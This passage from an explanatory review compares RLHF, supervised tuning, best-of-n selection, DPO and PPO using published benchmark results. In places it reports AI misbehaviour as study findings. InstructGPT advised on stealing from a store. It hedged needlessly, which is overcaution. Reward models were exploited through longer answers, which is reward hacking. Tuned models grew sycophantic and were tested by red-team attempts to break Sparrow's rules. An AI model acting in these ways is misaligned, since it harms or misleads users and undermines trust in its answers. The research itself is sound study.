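The supervised model often avoided falsehood by saying little. Automatic scoring models rated 52% of its answers true, but only 27% both true and informative. InstructGPT's figures were 71% and 69%. When the supervised model was given sample answers and told to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 85% of its answers were true but only 21% were useful. However, the researchers acknowledged that automatic scoring exaggerated the gains from PPO. Human judges found smaller improvements, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

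These results give mixed support to Schulman's argument that reinforcement learning should make models more truthful. RLHF did better than imitation on general questions, where the model had to rely on what it had learned, but worse when the correct information was in the prompt.

The toxicity scores in the table come from prompts that asked for a polite and respectful continuation. With those prompts, imitation alone produced nearly all of the reduction in toxicity. Without that request, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3, and human judges rated the supervised model the least toxic. They also rated its continuations the least plausible and liked them least, so some of its low toxicity probably came from weak responses.

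When the prompt asked for offensive language, the toxicity score was 0.285 for GPT-3, 0.256 for the supervised model and 0.400 for InstructGPT. InstructGPT was better at following instructions, including harmful ones. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without being caught, it gave advice, while GPT-3 only listed similar questions. OpenAI had told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The result therefore reflects OpenAI's instructions as well as RLHF itself.

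InstructGPT also hedged too much. When it was asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin, its answer was that nobody could predict this accurately, followed by several possibilities. The researchers suspected that labelers had followed their instructions to reward caution, and that the reward model had learned to favour it.

### Losses on public tests

Both methods made GPT-3 worse at some tasks outside the training data. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. Higher scores are better on every test, but the scales differ.

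| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

On the first three tests, PPO alone hurt performance far more than imitation did. Shenfeld and colleagues later found the reverse when they rewarded correct answers. A reward model trained on customers' requests does not reward the language model for staying good at translation.

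The extra pretraining term recovered most of the losses without reducing labelers' preference for the model. Strengthening the KL penalty worked much less well. On the smallest model, even a penalty a hundred times the usual size did not restore the scores, and it greatly reduced the reward.

The repair was incomplete. Without worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP, while GPT-3 scored 27.5. The supervised model scored 15.8, so imitation also caused a similar loss.

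### The cost in computing

Training the 175-billion-parameter supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and RLHF with the pretraining term took 60. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640, so supervised tuning used about 0.13% as much computing and RLHF about 1.6%.

RLHF thus used twelve times as much compute as the supervised method it beat. This is probably less unfair than it sounds, because the supervised model had too few suitable demonstrations to make good use of more compute. Its loss on new demonstrations began to rise after a single pass through the training data, and the researchers had already tested different training lengths to find the one that worked best.

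Both methods were cheap for a company that had already paid for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues argued that OpenAI's customers would gain more from this kind of tuning than from a larger pretrained model. The comparison leaves out the labelers' wages. The earlier summarization project required substantial labour and computing. Training its 6.7-billion-parameter model with PPO took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days.

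### Gains on problems with right answers

Labelers' preferences are a natural test of preference training, but they may exaggerate the model's gain in capability. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affected performance on questions with known answers in *Does RLHF Scale?*. They trained the Chinese model GLM4-9B by supervised fine-tuning and then applied PPO, sampling four responses to each prompt.

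| Test | Supervised | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 48.2 | 51.4 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 27.8 | 30.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.3 | 85.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 71.4 | 71.0 |
| Average | 50.7 | 52.3 |

The gains were about three points or less, and two of the five scores fell slightly. Most of the improvement came early in PPO training. After that, the reward kept rising but the test scores barely moved. Larger language models also benefited less when the reward model stayed the same size.

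These small gains came partly from labels marking answers to mathematics and programming problems as right or wrong, which the reward model learned from along with human comparisons. Hou and colleagues also did not give the supervised model an equal amount of extra data. The experiment shows what this PPO stage added to a model that already had supervised training. It added less than the preference studies might suggest, but a small change in accuracy can accompany a large change in win rate because people also care about length, tone and completeness.

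### Splitting a fixed budget

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) used more than 1,000 training runs to compare ways of dividing a fixed labelling budget. Raghavendra also led the earlier study comparing LIMA's examples with mathematics problems.

The researchers tested summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, mainly on pretrained Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each task, they used between 100 and 20,000 training examples and varied the mix from all demonstrations to all comparisons. They trained each model on its demonstrations first, then on its comparisons with DPO instead of PPO. Within each task, both kinds of data came from people or both came from a model, so differences between human and machine-written examples could not decide the result.

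With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons worked best, often with about three comparisons per demonstration. The total number of examples was fixed, so extra examples can't explain these gains.

The right mix of demonstrations and comparisons could make up for having much less data. On three of the four tasks, 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons did as well as 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. This suggests that buying more demonstrations would not always have closed the gap with preference training.

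That conclusion is harder to apply to InstructGPT. Raghavendra and colleagues trained and tested models on the same kind of task, whereas most of OpenAI's demonstrations answered a different kind of prompt from those in the test. Demonstrations that better matched the test prompts might have helped the supervised GPT-3, even if more of the original kind would not have.

Comparisons were much less useful without demonstrations. DPO alone barely improved the smaller models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama eventually improved at summarization and instruction following, but only modestly in mathematics. Results on analytical tests such as GSM8K rose by 15 to 20% when less than 10% of the budget was spent on demonstrations before DPO.

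To find out why, the researchers read 50 of the answers to mathematics problems. The pretrained model often gave only a word or a phrase, even when instructed to reason step by step. DPO penalizes movement away from its starting model, so a style the starting model rarely uses is hard to learn. Weakening the penalty helped slightly. A small number of demonstrations solved most of the problem by making step-by-step answers common before DPO began.

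In these experiments, demonstrations taught models a new way of answering, and comparisons improved models that already answered in roughly the right way. Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well looks most plausible when data is scarce. Once a developer can afford several thousand examples, it is usually better to spend part of the budget on comparisons.

For their main results, the researchers assumed that a demonstration costs as much as a comparison. Actual costs depend on the task and on who does the work. When the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce mathematics data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. At those prices, a developer could buy about two comparisons for the price of one demonstration, which would strengthen the case for comparisons. The cost difference could disappear for a one-line answer that a labeler can write in seconds.

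*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) extended this kind of test to reinforcement learning as well as methods like DPO. It identified every split of the annotation budget that came within a set margin of the best result, for margins from 2% to 10%. A wide range of splits met even the small margins, and the range widened as models grew. This held across tasks and model families, and when the two kinds of data had different costs.

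A wide range of splits between demonstrations and preference training can work well even when the best split gives a fourfold saving in data. If performance rises slowly with the number of examples, two splits can differ by only a few percent in score even though the worse one would need several times as much data to catch up. A developer with a large model and a fixed budget therefore has little reason to search for the exact split. The wide range does not by itself mean that demonstrations alone are good enough, because a split with many demonstrations can still include some preference training.

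## Getting the preference gain without reinforcement learning

InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the supervised GPT-3 reflects both the comparisons and PPO. The simplest way to separate their effects is to keep the reward model and replace PPO with best-of-n sampling.

### The mathematics of best-of-n

Take all the responses that the starting model might write to a prompt, and let u be the share of them that score no higher than a given response. The median response has u = 0.5 and the best has u = 1. If a program draws n responses, a given one wins only if the other n − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the winner, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of each response by

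n × u^(n−1)

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives this density. With n = 16, the best response becomes 16 times as probable and the median response about 2,000 times less probable.

The KL divergence from the starting model is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns. Among those responses, the average of ln u is −1/n, so

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

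For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for KL divergence with natural logarithms). The formula is exact only if no two responses tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is otherwise an upper limit. For example, a model that always gives the same answer has a KL divergence of zero however many samples the program draws.

The RLHF optimum multiplies each probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Best-of-n multiplies each probability by n × u^(n−1), which equals n × exp((n − 1) ln u). This has the same form, with ln u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n therefore gives exactly the same result as perfect RLHF training on this reward, which depends on a response's rank instead of its raw score.

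With raw scores, reinforcement learning can in principle do slightly better than best-of-16. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The RLHF optimum moves the whole distribution up by m standard deviations, at a KL divergence of m²/2. At best-of-16's divergence of 1.84, the gain is √(2 × 1.84), or about 1.92 standard deviations. No other way of changing the model can beat this at the same divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a limit of the same square-root form for any rewards whose extremes are about as rare as a normal distribution's.

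| n | KL divergence | Gain from best-of-n | Largest possible gain | Win rate against one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 98% |

The gains are in standard deviations of the reward. The win rate against a fresh response is n/(n + 1), because that response and the n candidates all come from the same model and each is equally likely to be the best. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) finds that this is less than one percentage point below the highest win rate any method could reach at the same KL divergence.

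All these figures take the reward model's scores as the truth, so the gain that people notice will be smaller.

### What sixteen samples cost

Best-of-16 uses extra compute on every question, while RLHF uses most of its extra compute during training. InstructGPT's RLHF training took 60 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10²¹ operations. By a common rule of thumb, generating one token takes two operations per parameter, so a 100-token answer from a 175-billion-parameter model takes about 3.5 × 10¹³ operations, and fifteen extra answers take about 5 × 10¹⁴. By this rough estimate, best-of-16 would use more extra compute than RLHF after about ten million questions. A research project might never reach that number, though a popular chatbot soon would.

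The gain also grows slowly with n. Going from 16 samples to 64 quadruples the compute but adds less than 0.6 of a standard deviation.

### Selection and reinforcement learning in three systems

Three projects from 2021 and 2022 tested different combinations of supervised training, reinforcement learning and selection by a reward model. All three systems answered questions using web searches and showed evidence for their answers, which made factual claims easier for people to check.

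In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to use a text-based web browser. OpenAI's contractors recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of searching and answering, and compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers trained a supervised model on the demonstrations and a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. They then used the reward model for both PPO and best-of-n.

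*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that supports each answer with a word-for-word quotation. The researchers prompted the pretrained model for candidate answers, asked contractors to rate them, and trained on the good ones instead of human-written demonstrations, much as OpenAI did with FeedME. They also trained a reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs.

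*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a dialogue model with 70 billion parameters built by another DeepMind team. The team trained one reward model on people's preferences and another to predict whether a reply broke any of 23 rules, such as a ban on financial advice. Sparrow generated four candidate replies without searching and four using search results, then returned the one with the best combined score from the two reward models. Its supervised version learned from replies that people had preferred and from conversations in which the model broke no rule.

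In the table, the WebGPT row gives win rates against the supervised model. The other rows give the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported by the evidence shown. The number of candidates is in brackets.

| System and questions | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Supervised with selection | Reinforcement learning with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, mostly ELI5 | 50 (by definition) | 58 | 68 (64) | little better than selection alone |
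| GopherCite, short factual questions | 50.4 | 60.9 | 80.0 (64) | 74.8 (64) |
| GopherCite, ELI5 | 36.4 | 46.3 | 57.9 (64) | 66.9 (16) |
| Sparrow, dialogue | 57 | 68 (2) | 76 (8) | 78 (8) |

In every row, selecting among the supervised model's answers worked better than reinforcement learning without selection. (Sparrow's reinforcement learning figure includes a choice between two candidates, one with evidence and one without.) Human preference comparisons could therefore produce a large gain without reinforcement learning, as long as the developer could generate the extra samples. When few or no extra samples were possible, reinforcement learning still added about ten points.

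Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons why best-of-n selection did better than PPO. Drawing 64 answers uses more computing, but it lets the system visit many more websites and evaluate afterwards which were useful. It also needs almost none of the careful tuning that PPO requires. Finally, the reward model was trained mainly on answers from supervised and best-of-n models, so it may have been easier for PPO to exploit.

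It is less clear whether reinforcement learning adds anything to selection. In WebGPT it added little. In GopherCite it lowered the score on short factual questions and raised it on ELI5, but each test had only about 120 questions and a margin of error of around seven points. Menick and colleagues thought that reinforcement learning had made the model's answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from. They had also trained with a higher proportion of ELI5 questions, which may explain why the two results differ.

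Sparrow provides the best case for combining reinforcement learning with selecting the best of several replies. Reinforcement learning hardly changed how often the evidence supported the selected reply, but the combination did best overall when Glaese and colleagues also measured people's preferences and how well the model resisted attempts to make it break its rules. Participants who tried to make the combined version break a particular rule succeeded 8% of the time.

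The Sparrow results also show how weak a supervised baseline can be. The pretrained model, given only a prompt and allowed to decide when to search, produced supported and plausible answers 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the supervised model, though supervised training did make the model less likely to break rules. In WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues closed much of the gap they had first seen between the supervised model and PPO by tuning the supervised model's training length and sampling settings.

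Labelers preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to single answers 68% of the time, far below the 98% expected if they always agreed with the reward model. Part of the difference is that labelers often disagree with each other about answers of similar quality. Even so, a 68% win rate would be hard to reach with more demonstrations. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the supervised model's reward by about 0.13, which corresponds to a 53% win rate. A 68% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 0.75, or nearly six doublings. If the trend continued, OpenAI would have needed more than 300,000 demonstrations to match the gain from selection, which used 16,000 comparisons.

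### Training on the selected answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning avoids drawing many samples for every user request. The developer samples n responses to each training prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward-model score and trains the model on it with the ordinary supervised loss. If the model copied these choices perfectly, it would produce best-of-n quality from a single sample. The method is also called expert iteration, especially when the developer repeats it.

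Rejection-sampling fine-tuning becomes more powerful when repeated. After one perfect round of best-of-4, the model's typical output is the best of four responses from the original model. Taking the best of four of those gives the best of 16. Two rounds therefore match best-of-16 with eight samples per prompt, and three rounds match best-of-64 with twelve. PPO takes this further by drawing new samples after every small update. Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning for the early versions of its chat model and later added PPO on top, according to *Llama 2* (2023).

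Real models do not copy perfectly. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides the best direct test of several methods. It first trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 of Alpaca's demonstrations. Crowd workers then compared pairs of this model's responses to another 10,000 instructions, at a total cost of about $3,000. Each method started from this supervised model and used the same comparisons. For the final test, the workers judged the models' responses to 805 instructions against those of text-davinci-003.

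| Method | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Pretrained LLaMA | 6.5% |
| Supervised, 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% |
| Supervised, 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% |
| Further supervised training on the winner of each pair | 37.9% |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% |
| Best-of-n | 50.7% |
| PPO | 55.1% |

Imitation produced most of the improvement. The first 10,000 demonstrations added about 420 Elo points, and PPO added about 75. Using five times as many demonstrations did not help. But an OpenAI model had written the demonstrations, so the supervised model may have inherited some effects of preference training.

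Best-of-n achieved a little over half of PPO's gain in win rate. The remaining gap of 4.4 points is less than twice its standard error of about 2.5, so chance could explain it. Expert iteration, which trained a model on best-of-n outputs, kept very little of the best-of-n gain. Dubois and colleagues concluded that training this gain into a model is not straightforward, and that this may be why more complex algorithms such as PPO are useful.

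Training on the winner of each pair, which the researchers called "binary FeedME", made the model worse. This result is weak evidence about OpenAI's FeedME, which kept only outputs with the top rating, because the winner of a pair can still be a poor answer.

Some of the gain from preference training came from longer responses. The supervised model's responses averaged 278 characters, best-of-16 raised the average to 570, and PPO's responses were longer still. The crowd workers tended to favour longer answers, and they preferred the small PPO model to ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to keep its answers short. In a separate automatic test without that limit, ChatGPT had a win rate of 89% and the PPO model 44%.

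The same project shows how an AI judge can mislead researchers about these methods. With human comparisons, pushing the reward higher eventually lowered the win rate. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied all the preferences, this decline disappeared. Best-of-1,024 also looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. GPT-4's choices were more consistent than people's, so the reward model's training data contained less noise to exploit. The researchers had to use 13 different simulated judges and randomly reverse a quarter of the training choices to reproduce the human pattern.

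### Direct preference optimization

Best-of-n and rejection-sampling fine-tuning both need a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed that as well. DPO starts from the RLHF optimum. If the language model p_θ is the optimum for some reward, that reward must be

r(x, y) = β log[ p_θ(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

A language model and its starting point therefore define a reward between them. Z is very hard to calculate, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

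−log σ( β log[ p_θ(y_w | x) / p_SFT(y_w | x) ] − β log[ p_θ(y_l | x) / p_SFT(y_l | x) ] )

At the start of training p_θ equals p_SFT, so both logarithms are zero. The model in effect gives the labeler's choice a probability of 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and an update doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser. The quantity in brackets becomes 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. Training continues to push the two probabilities apart, but each pair has less effect on the model as the probability it gives the labeler's choice rises, as in reward-model training.

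Direct preference optimization is much simpler than PPO. The developer needs the comparisons, the language model and a frozen copy of its starting version. Training requires no value function and no text generation, which is usually the slow part of PPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also lists greater stability as an advantage.

One weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. If an update halves the winner's probability and cuts the loser's to an eighth, the loss is also 0.63. Both responses have become less likely, so the lost probability must have gone to responses that nobody compared.

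*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three possible responses. The starting model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. In the only comparison, the first is preferred to the second. DPO can reduce its loss to zero by giving the second response a probability of zero, however it divides the remaining probability between the other two. It could therefore give 0.1 to the first response and 0.9 to the third. PPO cannot do this, because the KL penalty for giving any probability to the third response is infinite.

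The researchers used this example to prove that DPO can reach every solution that PPO can, as well as some that PPO can't. But the proof needs a response with a probability of exactly zero, and language models normally give every response a probability above zero. When they do, every solution that DPO can reach also corresponds to a reward model that fits the comparisons equally well, and PPO could reach the same solution with that reward model. This agrees with Swamy and colleagues' theorem that the two methods have the same optimum under ideal conditions.

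Unlike DPO, PPO draws samples from the current model and applies the KL penalty to them, so it can discourage drift towards unfamiliar responses. In an artificial experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the comparison data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses improbable.

### DPO against PPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* claimed results as good as PPO's or better, with almost no tuning. But Xu and colleagues reported that PPO beat DPO in all their tests, from dialogue to programming, and argued that earlier studies had run PPO badly. Their improvements to PPO included using larger batches, rescaling the advantages and slowly updating the reference model used for the KL penalty. On a set of competition programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter PPO model scored 22.4%, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, a somewhat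 larger earlier model. The score is impressive, but this comparison is with another group's system rather than with DPO.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. For each of five datasets, they trained one model with DPO and one with PPO on the same comparisons, using at most 60,908 per dataset. Every model started from Tülu 2, a supervised version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks, on which the supervised model averaged 56.8.

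| Source of the comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (users' choices) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Stack Exchange (users' votes) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF (paid annotators) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (AI-generated data) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (AI-generated data) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO every time, but by only 0.7 points on average. The choice of comparison data mattered much more, with the average score after DPO ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. On UltraFeedback, DPO gained 4.2 points over the supervised model, and PPO gained 5.4.

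The differences between PPO and DPO were larger on some individual skills than on average. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Models trained with PPO were far more likely to work through a mathematics problem step by step, which may explain their better reasoning. Some of PPO's lead in coding came from cases where DPO made the model worse. Training on Nectar with DPO lowered the supervised model's coding score from 45.1 to 39.0, while it was 45.6 after PPO.

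PPO's average lead of 2.3 points over DPO in safety comes almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena. Training on it reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods were within a point of each other. PPO may have learned less from comparisons in which volunteers favoured unsafe answers.

The study also found that PPO could not make full use of a better reward model. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data, the gain from best-of-n rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points. PPO's average on the full set of benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, though its score on school mathematics improved by five points.

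Swamy and colleagues later succeeded in applying the DPO loss to newly sampled pairs, which suggests that a developer can get some of the advantage attributed to PPO by drawing new samples between rounds of DPO.

### What open recipes adopted

Ivison and colleagues' results also show what each stage of an open recipe contributed. The last two columns are for alternative models, both trained on UltraFeedback starting from the supervised model.

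| Skill | Pretrained | Supervised | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 52.0 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 56.0 |
| Reasoning | 37.0 | 47.8 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
| Coding | 30.7 | 45.1 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Truthfulness | 32.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
| Safety | 32.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| Instruction following | not reported | 44.2 | 52.8 | 54.4 |

Supervised training produced nearly all of the improvement in safety and most of the improvement in reasoning and coding. Preference training mainly improved truthfulness and instruction following, and DPO was enough to get most of that gain. Using PPO instead of DPO added another one or two points on most skills.

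For a developer with a large model, a gain of that size may not justify using PPO. Meta tried PPO for Llama 3 but chose DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less computing for large models and performed better, especially on tests of following precise instructions. In each of several rounds, Meta used a reward model to select responses for supervised training and then applied DPO. It drew most of the comparisons for each round from the best models of earlier rounds, which kept the data close to what the current model would write. It also modified the DPO loss to keep the probability of the preferred responses from falling.

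For *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI released versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after RLVR, so anyone can test what each stage changed. The team also tried rejection sampling and a form of DPO with fresh samples, but gained little from either. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later family of the institute's models, which went through supervised training, preference training and reinforcement learning in the same order.

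The reinforcement learning at the end of these recipes has a different purpose from InstructGPT's. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes RLVR on two sets of mathematics problems and on prompts with constraints that a program can check. These rewards don't use human comparisons, so an improvement from the DPO version to the final version is not evidence for RLHF.

The preference stage has changed too, and Olmo 3's used neither human comparisons nor reinforcement learning. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), in half of the 250,000 main DPO pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the winning response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the losing one, so nobody had to judge them. A GPT model judged the other half. The stage still produced a fault that people often associate with RLHF. In the 7-billion-parameter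 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with whatever the user believes, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR.

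## Which behaviours changed and which abilities did not

People may prefer a model's responses because they are more often correct, follow instructions more closely, are less often unacceptable, or have a style that judges like. A win rate combines all of these, so a tuned model that wins 60% of its comparisons may have become better at solving problems, or it may only write longer answers. To separate these causes, researchers have given models exams with known answers, compared responses of similar length, and tested models on unfamiliar requests and on prompts that invite flattery or harm.

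### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the pretrained GPT-4 averaged 73.7% across 28 sets of multiple-choice exam questions, and the version after RLHF averaged 74.0%.

Individual scores moved much more than the average. RLHF raised 13 scores and lowered 15. Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Many of the question sets were small, and the fall in microeconomics amounts to four questions out of 30. The average also gives a mathematics contest with 25 questions the same weight as a medical test with 1,080. The score on the medical test fell from 77.9% to 74.7%. Weighting every question equally turns the overall gain of 0.3 points into a loss of about 0.2, so RLHF barely changed the overall score under either weighting.

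Both models received a few-shot prompt that looked like an answer key, with worked explanations that each ended in the letter of the answer. The pretrained model only had to continue the document, so its score did not depend on its ability to follow instructions. OpenAI did not compare the two models on essay questions because it asked those as plain instructions, which would probably have favoured the RLHF model. Two models with equal exam scores could therefore differ greatly for a user who types a question without any examples.

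The tuned GPT-4 had also learned from supervised examples, so the exam results combine the effects of imitation and RLHF. Hou et al. and Ivison et al. separated the two effects in smaller models, and in both experiments PPO changed scores on knowledge tests by less than one point.

GPT-4 is an old model, but repeating the test on a current one would show less about RLHF. Developers now often add RLVR, which rewards correct answers directly, so a rise in exam scores after tuning could come from RLVR instead.

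### Confidence and truthfulness

RLHF did change how well GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. On part of MMLU, the test of knowledge in many subjects, OpenAI found that the pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated and the tuned version was significantly less so.

The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how this can happen without any change in exam scores. Suppose the starting model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the answer it favours is right 70% of the time in such cases. Suppose also that more plausible-looking answers earn a higher reward, equal to the logarithm of their starting probability. With β = 0.5, the optimum multiplies each probability p by p², which gives p³. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.93 and 0.07. The model still favours the same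 answer and is still right 70% of the time, but the probability it assigns to that answer is now far too high.

This example is artificial, but *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, likewise describes the outputs of RLHF models as skewed towards the more likely answers. That may help users who want a single answer, but anyone who relies on the probabilities to decide when to check an answer is worse off.

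Truthfulness improved on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the pretrained GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 but the RLHF version did much better. When asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, GPT-4 chose "yes" over the familiar saying. InstructGPT had made a similar gain over its supervised baseline. A pretrained model predicts what people write, and people often repeat sayings and myths. Since the exam scores hardly moved, tuning probably changed GPT-4's choice of answers more than its knowledge. However, OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained any of the test questions, so memorization may account for some of the improvement.

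### Length as the reward

In the clearest test of style, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of PPO's benefit came from longer answers. They started from supervised versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and used three sets of comparisons: WebGPT's human judgements, votes on Stack Exchange, and RLCD, a collection of conversations in which a model wrote both the better and the worse response. PPO lengthened the average answer on all three, from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

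The researchers grouped the answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much PPO raised the reward within each band. This within-band gain made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 53% on Stack Exchange and 27% on RLCD. The rest came from longer answers. On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, few answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths, so the researchers repeated the test with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer. The within-band shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%.

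They next removed the reward model and gave PPO a reward that depended only on length:

R(y) = 1 − | length(y) / L − 1 |

Here L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. The score does not depend on whether the answer is true or relevant.

The table shows win rates against the supervised model on 500 prompts for each dataset, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The judges were AI models that imitate human annotators.

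| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight supervised answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward reproduced six of the eight points that PPO gained on WebGPT and all of the gain on the other two datasets. The differences between the top two rows are no larger than the sampling error, which is about two points for each figure.

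The bottom two rows show that the judges did not simply choose longer answers. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight supervised answers gave longer responses than training with the length reward did, yet they won only 48% of the time. On RLCD, removing the KL penalty made the answers much longer and erased nearly all of the gain. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, and so leads the model to write more descriptive answers. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the claim that these reward models added little beyond a crude length target than for the claim that the extra text was worthless.

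The reward models were also fairly weak. WebGPT's predicted held-out human choices with 61.5% accuracy, where chance is 50%. When the researchers balanced its training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, accuracy fell to 52.6%. InstructGPT's reward model, tested on different data, predicted its labelers' choices about 72% of the time and may have learned more than a preference for length.

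### What remains after correcting for length

An evaluator can compare only answers of similar length, as in the bands above, or can estimate the effect of length statistically. The second approach adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (r_A − r_B) + γ × (length of A − length of B)

The evaluator estimates γ, the effect of answer length on the log-odds of winning, from many comparisons, then calculates the win rate the model would have if the lengths were equal. Suppose a model wins 63% of its comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.53, and its answers are 100 tokens longer than its opponent's. If 100 extra tokens add 0.40 to the log-odds, 0.13 remains, and the corrected win rate is 53%.

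The correction for length is reliable only if the data contain long and short answers from both models. It can also remove too much, since a longer answer may be better for covering more of the question.

How much of RLHF's advantage remains after correcting for answer length varies with the task and the reward model. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization study, most of the advantage over imitation remained. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, PPO's improvement disappeared in two of their three settings.

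PPO does not always make answers longer. *Back to Basics* (2024) reports an experiment on Anthropic's conversation data in which a Llama model trained with PPO gave the shortest answers of any method, averaging 16 tokens. The model trained with DPO gave the longest, averaging 104.

### Unfamiliar requests

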